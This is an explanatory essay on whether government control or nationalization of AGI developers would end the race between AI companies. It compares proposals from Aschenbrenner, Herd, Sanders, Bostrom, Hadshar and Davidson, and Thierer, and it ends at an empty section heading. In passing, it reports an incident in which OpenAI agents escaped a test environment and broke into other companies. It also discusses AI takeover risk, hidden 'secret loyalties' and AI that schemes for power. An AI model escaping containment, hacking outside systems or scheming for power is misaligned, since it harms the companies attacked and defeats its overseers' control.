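# Government control of AGI as a way to end the race between developers

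## What government control of advanced AI means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, and most of the leading ones are in the United States. Some also aim to build superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best human experts in every field. Many people who study AI safety worry about this competition, and some have concluded that a government should take over development from the companies, or at least have the power to stop it. People use "government control" to mean anything from a company's promise to let officials test a model to a state laboratory with a legal monopoly.

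The worry behind the argument is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. This differs from misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to do harm. A state can reduce misuse by keeping a dangerous model away from criminals, but that does not address the risk that the model would evade its own operators. Addressing that risk requires someone to test the model, understand the results and be willing to wait.

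Competition discourages AI developers from waiting to run more safety tests. Suppose two developers are a month apart, and each could spend three more months on tests before training its next model. If both do so, neither gains on the other, but if only one does, it loses customers, staff and investors to its rival, which trains its model without the extra tests anyway. So each has a reason to skip the tests whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that everyone run them. Race dynamics is the usual name for this pressure to move faster and spend less on safety because a rival may get there first. Developers can face it without being greedy or careless, and one that thinks it is the most careful has, if anything, an extra reason to hurry.

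In December 2026, the frontier developers, meaning the organisations that train the most capable models, are companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest publicly available models. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are some months behind. The US government neither owns nor runs any of the American developers.

### From promises to a state project

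A government can get a hold on developers in many ways. From the lightest to the heaviest, roughly:

1. Under voluntary commitments, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 (the administration uses that term for all AI), companies promise to do certain things and break no law if they fail to.
2. Through purchasing conditions, an agency that buys AI sets terms on how the developer must test, secure or supply it, and a developer that dislikes the terms can give up the sale.
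3. With an equity stake, the state becomes a shareholder and gets whatever votes, board seats or vetoes come with the shares, which may be none.
4. Where the law demands approval before release, a developer may not offer a model to the public until a regulator agrees.
5. By emergency or export order, officials restrict or halt a particular model at short notice, as the Commerce Department did for a time in 2026 with one of Anthropic's.
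6. Compelled supply means that the state orders a company to provide its models or computing capacity on the state's terms, a power that US officials threatened to use against Anthropic in 2026 under the Defense Production Act.
7. Nationalization transfers a company or its assets into state ownership.
8. In a single state-run project, the government merges the developers into one organisation, bars everyone else from frontier work and directs the research itself.

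Forecasters disagree about how much control the United States government will take. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted close to full government control through a national project modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, replied the same year that the government was more likely to gain control gradually than to seize it, a process they called soft nationalization. In their account, officials respond to each new security concern with another measure, such as vetting a developer's customers and staff, classifying some of its research, capping large training runs, taking a say in who gets computing power, or asking for a seat on the board. No single step amounts to a takeover, but after enough of them it is hard to tell a regulated company from a nationalized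 one.

Cheng and Katzke treat full nationalization as a last resort, partly because of its cost. Google, Microsoft and Meta are each worth more than a trillion dollars and have integrated their AI work into the rest of their business, so the government could neither afford the whole companies nor easily separate out the AI work. American politicians have tended to favor private industry since the 1980s, and many credit competition for the country's lead. Investors would also fight a seizure in the courts and in Congress. The strongest reason, though, is that the government may not need to own anything. If it wants military access, secure model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model; whoever copies them has the model) and a way to keep the technology from China, it can get these through orders and contracts with much less trouble.

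These are obstacles for a government that sees AI as one important industry among others, but one that came to see superintelligence as a matter of national survival would probably find the money and the legal justification. Still, the forecast has held up fairly well so far. In June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order that asked, but did not require, developers to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). He had backed away from a reportedly stronger order a few weeks earlier.

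Cheng and Katzke predict soft nationalization but do not recommend it. They expect the United States to put its technological lead first and to avoid slowing its own developers unless an agreement also binds China. The government could therefore gain a good deal of control over the companies without ending the race between them.

### Owning, deciding and the number of projects

That possibility is easy to miss because people tend to treat three questions as one: who owns the developers, who decides what they train and release, and how many projects there are. The answer to one may not determine the answers to the others.

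A government's control over an AI developer it partly owns depends more on the terms of its stake than on the size. If it held 5 percent of the ordinary stock, the same managers would still decide what to train, they would face the same competitors, and the government could not stop a training run. The U.S. government's existing shareholdings tend to be similarly hands-off, and Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) reports that federal grants come with conditions that the shares lack. By contrast, when U.S. Steel merged with Nippon Steel, the White House obtained a "golden share" that lets the government veto plant shutdowns and certain other decisions (Deutscher, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, 2026). Chinese state investments in AI firms often bring decision rights too, according to the Congressional Research Service's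 *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Even a single share in an AI developer could let a government stop a training run if it carried the right veto.

A government could license one private company to do all frontier AI work and forbid everyone else from doing it, a little like AT&T's former position in American telephone service. The state would not own the company, which would have no domestic rivals to race against. The state's control would depend on the terms of the licence, but it might be extensive because the state could threaten to revoke the licence.

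The reverse case is a ministry that owns three laboratories and makes them compete. The minister could in principle order all three to slow down. But if the ministry gives next year's budget to whichever laboratory shows the best results, each director has much the same reason to skip safety tests as the chief executive of a private company. Competition between government laboratories has a precedent in the United States, which set up a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952 partly to give Los Alamos a competitor.

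State ownership is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to end a race. A race could end if someone had authority over every competitor and was willing to use it to slow them down. For this purpose, the useful meaning of government control is a state's power to decide what developers train, release or stop, whether or not it owns them.

### The 2026 proposals for public stakes

In 2026, American political debate about government control of AI was mostly about ownership. The federal government already held shares in chipmakers, miners and quantum computing companies, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* put the total at 30 announced investments worth $26.7 billion. Three plans would have given the government shares in AI developers as well.

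OpenAI itself pressed for the government to take a stake in the company. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had by June been discussing the idea with White House officials for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares to finance a government investment fund, which could pay dividends to American households. In July the reported figure was 5 percent, worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, with similar stakes in other developers a possibility. Deutscher added that the plan might need an act of Congress, and that nobody knew whether officials would ask for a veto like the one in the U.S. Steel deal. Without a veto, the plan would share the financial gains from the race without changing how the companies develop AI or how fast.

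Trump liked the idea of government stakes in AI companies but left the terms open. The Congressional Research Service found that the White House had published no details as of July. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) describes the stakes under discussion as voluntary. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in an interview published on 1 October, Trump said no when asked whether he would nationalize the leading laboratories and "I might" when asked about shares. Anthropic and the administration had both denied discussing a stake in that company.

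Trump's model for these stakes is Intel. The government acquired 9.9 percent of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion in August 2025, and by May 2026 the holding was worth more than $50 billion, according to Quartz (2026). Trump said he should have asked for more. Axios calculated that 2 percent of an AI company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion, which gives the government a financial incentive to help such companies grow. In the October interview, which TIME (2026) printed in full, Trump said that the United States was ahead in AI "by a lot" and that he wanted to keep winning. If such stakes changed the speed of development at all, they would probably increase it. They could also make it harder to restrain the companies later. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* cites Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, who argues that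 a government cannot regulate AI companies neutrally while it owns part of them.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont would go much further. In June he introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, that would make large AI companies hand half their equity to a public fund. It would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centers, computing hardware or advanced robotics, and firms with other lines of business would have to split off the AI part within 90 days. Companies would issue new shares to do this. *An End to AI Competition?*, a hostile analysis from the American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, gives the example of a company with 100 shares outstanding. It would issue 100 more to the Treasury, leaving existing owners with half the company. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces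 Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent annual payout would start at more than $1,000 for everyone in America.

Unlike the other two plans, this one would give the government power over the companies. The president would nominate seven commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the commissioners would vote the fund's shares and choose directors for each company's board. Those directors could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. Sanders says he wants the American people to be able to "slow it down".

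The commission could probably slow development at a single company, since half the votes are enough to block a resolution, though not to pass one alone. But the bill bars it from voting its shares in competing firms in any way that coordinates their competitive conduct, or has that effect. A common six-month pause on training at OpenAI and Anthropic looks very much like what this clause forbids, and without a common pause the commission can only slow one developer and let the others take the lead. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the clause when the public directors at every company have the same goals. It therefore expects coordination anyway, along with slower innovation, which it considers a drawback. Readers worried about loss of control may consider this outcome the bill's best feature, though an accidental one, since the commission's goals under the bill include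 fair competition among AI companies, and the yearly payout would rise and fall with the companies' value.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the Sanders plan as nationalization. That label fits the half of the companies' stock that would change hands, but under the bill's terms the companies would mostly keep racing.

The case for government control as a way to end the race starts from the risk that AI could escape human control and do irreparable harm. Preventing that takes time and money, and companies in a race have reason to spend too little of both, because one that slows down alone falls behind while the danger remains. A government can impose limits on all the companies within its borders, which they cannot do to one another. If it decided what they could train and release, most simply by putting all frontier work into one project, no developer would gain by neglecting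 safety, and there would be more time to work on it. This would succeed only if foreign rivals did not take the place of domestic ones, and if officials cared enough about loss of control to use the time well and were competent to run or supervise the work. The government's new power must also not become a worse danger than loss of control.

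## The case for putting development under government control

The argument that government control would end the race and make AI safer has five premises:

1. Competition leads developers to spend less on safety than they would without rivals.
2. No company can solve this by slowing down alone.
3. Only a state can impose limits on every developer in its territory.
4. A state that had removed commercial rivalry would spend the time it gained on safety.
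5. The fewer projects there are, the smaller the chance that one of them is reckless or malicious.

Anyone who accepts all five claims has a good reason to move a country's frontier AI work from companies to the state, but few supporters rely on all of them. Some mainly want fewer developers, some want to beat China, and some want to take a powerful technology away from its owners.

### From competition to a single project

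The history of the leading companies gives some support to the premise about competition. People who feared that corporations would develop AI recklessly founded OpenAI, and later Anthropic, believing they would do better. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that market incentives then turned both into corporations that protect their investors' money. Formal models of AI races also suggest that extra competitors can increase the danger.

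Antitrust law makes it risky for competing companies to agree to slow down together, and each company would have to trust the others to stop training runs that it cannot see. As the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* points out, a joint slowdown would require a way to verify that every company was complying.

A government can enforce rules instead of relying on trust. It can inspect data centers, punish evasion and take legal action against the executives of any company whose staff live in the country. But this shows only that the state should have the final say, which a regulator could have while the companies kept competing. Supporters of a government project must also argue that regulation would be too slow.

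In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems do the research on their own successors and make years of progress in months. He argues that nobody could write adequate safety standards in advance, because the problems would change from week to week. He compares managing this period to fighting a war, in which somebody has to make quick decisions with poor information.

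A single project might also have more time for safety testing. Suppose three American companies are each a month apart, and the first is nine months ahead of the best Chinese developer. The leader can spend about a month on extra tests before an American rival catches up. If the government merged the three companies, the merged project could spend nearly nine months on those tests and still be ahead of China. Aschenbrenner has this in mind when he writes that the West may want to "spend some of our lead" on safety.

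The premise that fewer projects would mean less risk rests partly on arithmetic. If each of *n* projects has the same independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 5 percent chance each, five projects carry a total risk of about 23 percent, and one project carries 5 percent. But a merger could change *p* as well as *n*. A single project with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe would be more dangerous than those five together, and a badly run or rushed state project might be that dangerous. The chances are also not really independent, because developers use similar methods. If the same flaw would cause all their projects to fail, having fewer projects reduces the risk less.

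### Herd's argument from fewer actors

Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), argued in 2025 that the number of AGI projects could matter a great deal, because of misuse as well as loss of control. Even if every developer learned to build an AGI that obeyed its owner, an owner with extreme religious or political ambitions might order it to seize power before anyone else could. The more owners there were, the more likely it would be that one of them tried. Herd's argument would therefore hold to some extent even if competition had no effect on safety spending.

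Herd does not think governments need to nationalize anything. Officials could begin by visiting the laboratories and asking to follow their progress, then take more control as AGI came closer. They would probably mention the legal consequences of refusing, and Herd thinks existing laws on the export of military technology are broad enough that companies would be unwise to fight them in court. He expects governments to recognize AI's power before its danger, and to want control because of that power.

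It is less clear whether governments could stop the technology from spreading. According to Herd, they slowed the spread of nuclear weapons dramatically and of missiles moderately, but failed to contain cryptography. Like cryptographic software, model weights are easy to copy, but training a frontier model takes large data centers, which are harder to hide. Herd expects control to be much harder if AGI turns out to need little computing power.

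Herd also thinks governments are typically more patient than companies, which would help with safety. But he fears that state control would put AGI into the hands of dangerous leaders and make the race with China more hostile, perhaps to the point of nuclear war. He would prefer the United States and China to limit the technology together, much as Washington and Moscow cooperated against nuclear proliferation, and to offer other countries a share of the civilian benefits. Herd does not know whether earlier government control would make a good outcome more likely, and he wants people to work that out before they campaign for it. If states are going to take control anyway, he thinks they may do more good by taking it while few others have the technology.

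### Aschenbrenner's Project

Aschenbrenner's main reasons for government control are military. He thinks superintelligence would be, at least at first, the most powerful weapon in the world, and that a startup is no more suited to develop it than Uber would have been to develop the atomic bomb.

He thinks the risk of theft is almost enough by itself to justify a government project. Chinese intelligence would make the model weights its main target, and a private company probably could not protect them without extensive help from American intelligence agencies. Protecting them would require strict vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, work in secure facilities, and guards for the data centers. He thinks safety also depends on this security, because if China has a copy of the weights, the world will depend on China's caution no matter how careful an American developer is.

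Aschenbrenner also objects to letting a chief executive command such a weapon, since the executive might be able to use it to overthrow the government. By then AI would have replaced most of the company's employees, so the executive would not need their cooperation. Aschenbrenner trusts the constitution, the courts and officers who refuse illegal orders more than he trusts the companies' governance, which he says collapsed the first time anyone tested it. He probably means the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023.

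Under the Project, as he calls it, the laboratories and cloud companies might merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture rather than be literally nationalized. The venture would deal with the Defense Department roughly as Boeing does. Congress would fund it, and the Senate might confirm its senior officials. Allied democracies would contribute researchers, chips and factories. Other countries would share in the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects, and companies could later sell civilian products.

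Others have since developed the security case, and in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) draws on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators and intelligence professionals. It covers how to set up a project and how one could fail.

This project would exist to win the race, which is a problem for anyone who wants government control in order to slow down. Aschenbrenner writes that its director would have "to build AGI, and to build it fast", and also keep it under control. In one situation he describes, safety measurements on the latest system are ambiguous, and delaying the next training run by three months would give more confidence, but intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He says that this decision needs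 a serious chain of command, and he admits that he is not confident a government would handle it well. He gives little reason to think that a government would choose the delay. Congress would have approved the director's budget in order to beat China, so the director would find it easier to defend rushing a training run than losing the lead.

Aschenbrenner may worry less about this than others would because, as Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, he thinks the standard plan for aligning AI will probably work. Dubach argues that this optimism is inconsistent with Aschenbrenner's call for wartime custody of the technology, but the two are consistent if the purpose of custody is to keep the weights from China. People who think AI will probably escape control unless developers slow down a lot cannot accept his priorities so easily. They would need the project to give up its lead, and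 perhaps risk coming second, whenever the tests went badly.

### The forecast so far

Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as a prediction that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, whether or not that is a good thing. He expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027.

Some of the conditions that Aschenbrenner thought would lead to a government project are in place. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes Stephen Witt of The New Yorker, who credits him with predicting that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the American defense budget, that Chinese spies would target AI companies, and that AI would outperform people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. Aschenbrenner also expected a frightening demonstration, such as an AI system hacking critical systems on its own. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a similar incident,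 in which its agents escaped a test environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The government is doing much more than it was in 2024, but its response does not yet amount to a government project. Besides the threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, the White House asked the company not to give more customers access to its Mythos model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* attributes the request to fears about the model's hacking abilities and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the government and more customers. No laboratories have merged, and Trump rejected nationalization in October.

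Some executives have taken the possibility seriously. Altman said in March that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", although Cassel's *Sam Altman wonders* suggests that Altman may not think it likely. In June, according to Fortune, Alex Karp, chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, said he had been warning other technology leaders for six months that the government would nationalize their companies.

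Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government project runs to the end of 2028, and he always said that Washington would act late and then suddenly, as it did with Covid. In 2024 he expected superintelligence by 2030, but in a letter to investors dated 24 November 2026 he said it would arrive in 2028, according to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. He had warned that a government that stepped in at the very end would have no time to secure the laboratories or build a merged one that worked. If the project does not begin until 2028 and his new date is correct, the government will have stepped in at the very end.

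### Public ownership and democratic control

On the American left, the usual argument for taking over the companies is about who should hold power. Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, made an early version of it in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in his newsletter, Forever Wars, in November 2025. He argued that if AI is as vital to national security as the industry's leaders say, it is too important to leave to a few billionaires. He proposed that when the investment bubble burst and the companies asked for a bailout, the government should use the Defense Production Act to take control of them for next to nothing, though he conceded that the act might not allow outright nationalization.

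Ackerman added loss of control to his case a year later, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). He cited an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Ackerman does not say whether he believes them. He writes that outsiders can only wonder whether the laboratories are building an extinction machine or committing fraud, and he wants to take the companies away from their owners in either case. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he calls taking them over a question of sovereignty. His case therefore holds up despite doubts about AGI, but it does not give a publicly owned developer any particular duty to slow down.

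If the markets reject OpenAI and Anthropic, Schneier and Sanders want Congress to turn the companies' research into national laboratories and run their data centers like public utilities. Scientists would cooperate instead of doing rival training runs, and the government would limit the computing power for training according to its cost and public benefit. The laboratories would stop trying to build AGI, a goal the two writers call fanciful and antisocial.

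A country that did this to all its AI developers would no longer be in the race. But the plan covers only two companies, and only if they fail. Google, Meta and Chinese developers could continue, and they might hire the researchers who did not want civil service pay. A market collapse would probably slow the race anyway, so the plan would take effect when it was less needed.

Two months earlier, in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), the same writers had favored a more modest plan. They too doubted that a government would regulate AI companies strictly while it owned part of them, and pointed to Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies but has not, in their view, made those companies greener. They proposed instead that governments build public models to compete with private ones, as Switzerland has done with Apertus. Apertus is too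 far behind the best models to make the race worse, but a government that built a frontier model would add another developer to the race.

### What each case depends on

| Premise | Herd | Aschenbrenner | Public ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition reduces safety work | Helps | Essential to his safety argument, but not to the military one | Helps |
| No company can slow down alone | Helps | Essential to his safety argument, but not to the military one | Unnecessary |
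| Only a state can bind every developer | Essential | Essential | Helps |
| A state would spend its lead on safety | Helps | Essential to his safety argument, but not to the military one | Unnecessary |
| Fewer projects are safer | Essential | Helps | Unnecessary |
| Further premise | States can stop AGI from spreading | Companies cannot protect their weights from China | Elected officials would be more accountable than private owners |

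Most of these premises are empirical. Researchers could test the one about competition by checking whether developers shorten their safety tests right after a rival releases a better model. The Commerce Department's temporary restrictions on an Anthropic model in 2026 are some evidence that a state can bind a developer at short notice. Nobody can measure directly how catastrophic risk changes with the number of projects, but investigators could compare the frequency and causes of serious incidents at different developers.

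OpenAI's July breach partly tested whether a company can stop alone. Altman said the breach forced the company to pause training, Axios reported, so a developer can evidently stop for a while without waiting for its rivals. But OpenAI was responding to an emergency, and a short pause delays a developer much less than several months of extra tests on a model that has not yet done anything alarming. In the same month, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the U.S. government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* lists senior executives among them. Many of these employees presumably know their employers' plans, and they did not think companies could manage a slowdown by themselves.

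Until a state has AGI, it is harder to test whether it would use its lead for safety. The best evidence may come from how governments have handled other dangerous technologies. The employees' statement is discouraging here. The Center for AI Safety notes that the statement's signatories think countries face the same competitive pressure as companies, which is why they asked Washington to support an international effort.

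Another argument for government control is that no private person should command a technology this powerful. Aschenbrenner and Ackerman agree on this, though on little else. Because it is a judgment about legitimate authority, they could still hold it even if government control did nothing to slow the race.

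## The case for several private developers under public rules

Aschenbrenner's worry about a chief executive who controls a superintelligence also applies to a state project. Its director would answer to a president who already commands an army, and no rival developer would have models good enough to expose or resist an abuse. Supporters of having several private developers think that competitors, customers and a government that builds no AI of its own would check one another better than officials inside one organisation could. The government would set the rules and could stop any company from training or releasing a model, just as regulators can ground an aircraft without owning the airline.

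### One Western project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask what would change if the United States merged its AGI projects or shut down all but the leading one. They are fairly sure that this would reduce racing between Western companies and concentrate power, but unsure how large either effect would be. They think it could either intensify or ease the race with China, and could make the theft of model weights either more or less likely.

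They conclude that nobody can yet tell whether a single project would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would be bad on balance, because concentrated power makes a coup and a permanent dictatorship more likely and the benefits look too small to compensate. They call the work a rough research note and list seven ways the guess could be wrong. They are more confident that anyone who feels very sure centralizing would be good is overconfident.

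The guess depends a lot on how likely AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which they say is lower than many people's estimate, and they have not modeled the trade-off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a merger would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth and add three percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of takeover is 10 percent, the merger removes two points of risk and adds three, but if it is 50 percent, the merger removes ten and still adds three. Someone who thinks takeover is likely could therefore accept Hadshar and Davidson's whole argument about power and still want a single project.

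Keeping several developers would also achieve little if one were bound to win outright, but Hadshar and Davidson doubt that one is. Rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the market and both cover their costs. They worry more about a company whose AI automates AI research and gives it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on all rivals. To prevent that, they suggest making the leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best. This would limit the leader's power but keep rivals close behind, leaving the leader less time for safety tests.

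They advise improving whichever arrangement comes about, since they think the difference between good and bad versions of each is larger than the difference between the two. A single project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share slightly weaker models with many companies that would adapt and sell them. If there were several projects, each could need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Under either arrangement, they want better protection for model weights and ways to detect "secret loyalties", which are hidden biases in an AI system that favor its developers or some other small group. An incompetent government would probably spoil both arrangements.

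When the essay appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Should there be just one western AI project?*, a commenter objected that every extra project adds to the chance of a misaligned AI, and that an aligned AI built three months earlier might not help much, because destroying is easier than protecting. Davidson replied that one responsible developer might also save the others, for example by sharing a solution to alignment or by showing in experiments that standard training methods produce AI that schemes for power. More projects would then make both a disaster and a rescue more likely. Davidson expected the rescue to matter more for the next few years, but thought this could reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. The commenter doubted that companies would give such valuable research to their competitors. In a later exchange, Davidson was more worried about racing and thought two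 projects were probably better than one but also better than six. The United States has about five frontier developers, so even he might want fewer than there are now.

Private companies can concentrate power too. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) discusses a version of this risk, in which AI progress becomes so fast that the first project to build AGI turns into a de facto world government. Corporate boards and shareholder votes have never had to control political power on that scale. A chief executive with a superintelligence could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it.

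According to the same note, however, a company is less likely than a state project to reach this position, because its government has far more force and can take the company over. But officials would have to notice the danger in time, and the takeover would still result in a state project, set up in haste. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favors a project run by several democracies over regulated companies, although concentration of power is one of its main reservations.

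### Bostrom's open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends private ownership mainly as fairer and more achievable than the alternatives. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a model in which one or more companies develop AGI and investors from all over the world can buy their shares. The host government sets safety rules and promises not to seize the companies. Bostrom regards the present situation as an imperfect version of this model. He offers the model for comparison with others and is not strongly convinced that it is the best.

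In one of his examples, anyone could buy shares with one vote each, but only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy shares with more votes. A single foreign country might own up to 20 percent. The company would keep some data centers abroad so that the US government could not seize everything, and the data centers might shut down unless enough countries regularly sent them a signed message.

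The government could still halt development until a company met its safety standards. Bostrom calls this a dual veto because a project would need the consent of both the company and the government, whereas a state project needs only the government's. With several companies, though, each can veto only its own work. Bostrom accepts that if one declines to build a harmful product, another may. He takes no position on whether there should be one company or several, and his model would allow the government to license just one.

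He compares the model with a national project like the Manhattan Project and with two international ones. The first would resemble CERN, the physics laboratory that European governments run jointly. The second would resemble Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a satellite network and voted roughly in proportion to what they had invested. Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, turned the comparison into ratings, using Bostrom's opinions where he had given them and filling in many of the others:

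| Criterion | Open global investment (several companies) | National project | CERN model | Intelsat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance by today's AI companies | Medium-high | Low | Low | Low |
| Needs massive government funding | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who shares benefits and control | Investors and host government | Host government | All governments | All governments |
| Concentration of power | Very low | High | High | Medium |
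| Effect on international conflict | Reduces it | Increases it | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| Time to set up | Months | Years | Years | Years |
| Difficulty of preventing theft | Medium | Low | High | High |
| Ability to enforce safety standards | Medium | Medium-high | Medium-high | Medium-high |

Bostrom's model does well on most of these criteria, but all three public models rate higher on enforcing safety standards. That criterion matters most to anyone who wants government control in order to prevent loss of control.

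Bostrom supports the claim about fairness with a calculation. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same share, to 1, where one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's population. If they owned equal shares of a national project and nobody else owned any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates the figure for worldwide stock ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, so even a very unequal stock market would spread ownership more evenly across the world. The calculation is less useful for judging who would be in charge, because control could be much more unequal than ownership. In Bostrom's example, founders could hold shares with 1,000 votes each.

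The legal argument is more persuasive. In a later version of the paper, Bostrom points out that Congress can override a treaty by passing a new law, while the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners, including foreign ones, when it takes their property. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to develop atomic energy together, and in 1944 they agreed to continue after the war. But Congress ended the cooperation in 1946, and the British had to build their own bomb at great expense. A foreign government might reasonably prefer shares it could defend in an American court to a promise of partnership, though American presidents have frozen foreign assets in emergencies.

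Shareholders, however, may reward speed. Bostrom himself lists pressure from activist investors among the reasons for AI companies to avoid the stock market, and wonders how a company would explain to Wall Street analysts that it had given up billions of dollars because its models might be conscious. A company that delayed a model by six months for safety tests would have to justify that to the same analysts. Bostrom can answer that the government should impose the delay. But he also wants political and business elites to own shares so that they will oppose nationalization. Strict regulation would lose them money too, so their ownership could make the companies harder to slow down.

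Wei Dai, a computer scientist, objects that the model would reward founders and early investors for increasing the risk of human extinction. According to Algon, Bostrom replied that current law does not tax people for this and that punishing them financially after the fact might be bad. He reportedly added that higher taxes would be compatible with his model if they did not approach 100 percent. This may be a fair answer about people who have already invested, but it gives future investors little reason to prefer a cautious company.

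### Thierer's market-liberal case

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects state control in every form, from full nationalization to minority stakes. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, so progress depends on letting many firms try and fail. A few years ago, the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms. Thierer expects that if officials chose which firms and methods to support, they would protect existing ones, companies would compete for political favor, and the United States would lose ground to foreign rivals.

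His best example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airline routes and prices. In the late 1970s, President Jimmy Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to help reform it. Kahn found the board so protective of existing airlines that he thought the only solution was to abolish it.

Thierer also fears that politicians would use their power over AI companies to influence the models' answers. The Trump administration has already used its special rights in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. He also cites the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war. He adds in the R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI* that AI companies with government shareholders might expect a bailout if the market crashed. Huddleston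 and DeHaven (2026), in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, suggest wider private ownership as another way to spread the wealth from AI, a position close to Bostrom's.

The concern about speech is serious however dangerous AI turns out to be. The argument about innovation is less effective against supporters of government control who worry about losing control of AI, because many of them want development to slow down and Thierer does not address the risk of losing control in the essay.

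Thierer also wants few of the public rules that other defenders of private development rely on. He prefers broad taxes and general regulations, and considers licensing and extensive reviews part of the problem. In *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, he warned that European and state rules were squeezing American AI companies.

Without new rules, developers would answer mainly to existing ones, which are weak. Both Trump's 30-day review and the White House Accord are voluntary. Liability law usually compensates people after an injury, which is no use if AI permanently escapes human control. In 2024, Hadshar and Davidson thought regulating the worst effects of racing was "pretty feasible", but two years later the federal government has made little progress.

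The airline example may even support stricter rules for AI. When the government stopped setting fares, it kept certifying aircraft and licensing pilots, so airlines could compete on price and routes but not by flying unsafe planes.

### Where the three disagree

If Congress licensed one company to do all frontier work and let people everywhere buy its shares, Bostrom could accept the arrangement, because ownership would be broad and the company could still refuse the government's requests. Hadshar and Davidson would probably fear the company's power whoever owned it, and Thierer would object that Congress had created a monopoly. A 5 percent federal stake without voting rights would bother Thierer much more than the others, since it would leave the number of developers unchanged and Bostrom is happy for governments to buy shares.

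They would also disagree about a law requiring every company to get approval before training a much more capable model. Hadshar and Davidson suggest such a law, and Bostrom's model is compatible with it. Thierer would expect the regulator to end up protecting OpenAI and Google from new competitors. He could well be right, because a long approval process is a much greater burden for a startup than for Google. But people who fear loss of control might accept fewer startups if the regulator could make all developers wait at the same time.

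## The case for state control only under an international agreement

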